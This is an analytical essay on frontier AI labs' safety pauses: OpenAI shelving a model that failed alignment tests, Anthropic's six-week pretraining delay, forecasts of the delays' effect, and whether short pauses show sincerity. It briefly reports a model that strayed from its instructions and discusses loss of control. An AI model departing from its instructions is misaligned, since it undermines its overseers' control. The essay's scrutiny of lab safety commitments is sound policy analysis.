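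OpenAI shelved a finished model after finding that it was not behaving as intended. This is in some ways more impressive than pausing a training run, because the company had already paid to train the model and customers were expecting it. The failed tests were also about alignment, which is much closer to loss of control than hacking skill is.

But OpenAI lost little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Altman had said that the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That sounds expensive, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman's November post described the pauses in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, but it gives no figure from them.

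Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that safety was the only reason for shelving the model. A model that strays from its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI might also have had a commercial reason to drop it. The decision therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that was profitable, popular and hard to control. No rival is known to have shelved a model in response, though a rival whose models had passed its tests would have had no reason to.

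### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is a clearer example because no incident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work. If they stay in their new jobs, the transfers could easily matter more than the delay.

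Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees. Using its model, it estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). On that estimate, Anthropic makes up about 94% of the lost time. This is possible because the company has postponed only one stage of training. Its staff can keep improving their methods and training existing models further, and the January run will benefit from what they learn.

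Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, and forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. But even if the delay were five times as long as estimated, it would be about two weeks. By the same method, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted before using new models in capabilities research would cause a longer delay. If the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of the 84 days that six waits add up to.

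Judging Anthropic only by the length of the delay is not entirely fair, since Amodei's stated aim was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a disaster even if the next model arrived on almost the same date. But the delay provides hardly any of the extra year or two he hopes for.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares extended their early gain and closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise does not show whether customers will leave in the spring because a rival has a better model.

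Readers of the blog post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next few weeks refining them, so it would be presenting its ordinary schedule as a sacrifice. Another replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle on a public lie of that kind. That is a fair response to the claim that the pause never happened, but a weaker one to the claim that it was convenient, since staff might not see that as wrongdoing. METR's team inside Anthropic is in the best position to settle the question, but it is not known to have reported on the pause.

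By early December no other company had announced a matching delay. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on the same day, which would bind everyone in future but did not delay any OpenAI model. One of StanislavKrym's readers estimated that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn. If so, the delay put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it seemed to, because its main rival had lost a similar amount of time.

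### What a short pause shows about a longer one

These episodes show that a company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News. The pauses also gave staff practice in deciding which jobs to stop and how to restart them securely.

It is harder to tell from short pauses whether a company would keep a promise to stop for years, or for good. A pause is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have been less likely to make it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company would keep such a promise. Suppose also that a company that would keep it has an 80% chance of announcing a six-week delay when its standards slip, and that one that would not keep it still has a 50% chance, because the delay costs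 little and earns good publicity. After the announcement, the observer should raise the estimate to about 41%. If the delay were so expensive that an insincere company had only a 10% chance of announcing it, the estimate should rise to about 77%.

By this standard the shelved model is probably the best evidence of the three, since OpenAI gave up a product it had already trained. Anthropic's delay is the weakest, behind its transfer of staff. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. A record like that should move the observer's estimate a little, and the direction depends on which episodes the observer counts.

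The pauses also differ in kind from the promises. In each pause, including the six-week wait for better security, the company expected to fix the problem and then continue more safely. A company that found it could not control a model, and did not expect to learn how, would have to stop without expecting to resume. It would be giving up the purpose for which investors had bought its shares, possibly while a rival trained something similar.

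OpenAI's Critical threshold is the closest thing to a real test, and it suggests where a stronger promise might fail. OpenAI reached the threshold, treated that as a reason for more safeguards, and released the model about a month later. The safeguards may well have been good enough, but OpenAI wrote the rule, judged when it applied and decided when it had complied. A promise never to build an uncontrollable system would currently leave all three to OpenAI as well.
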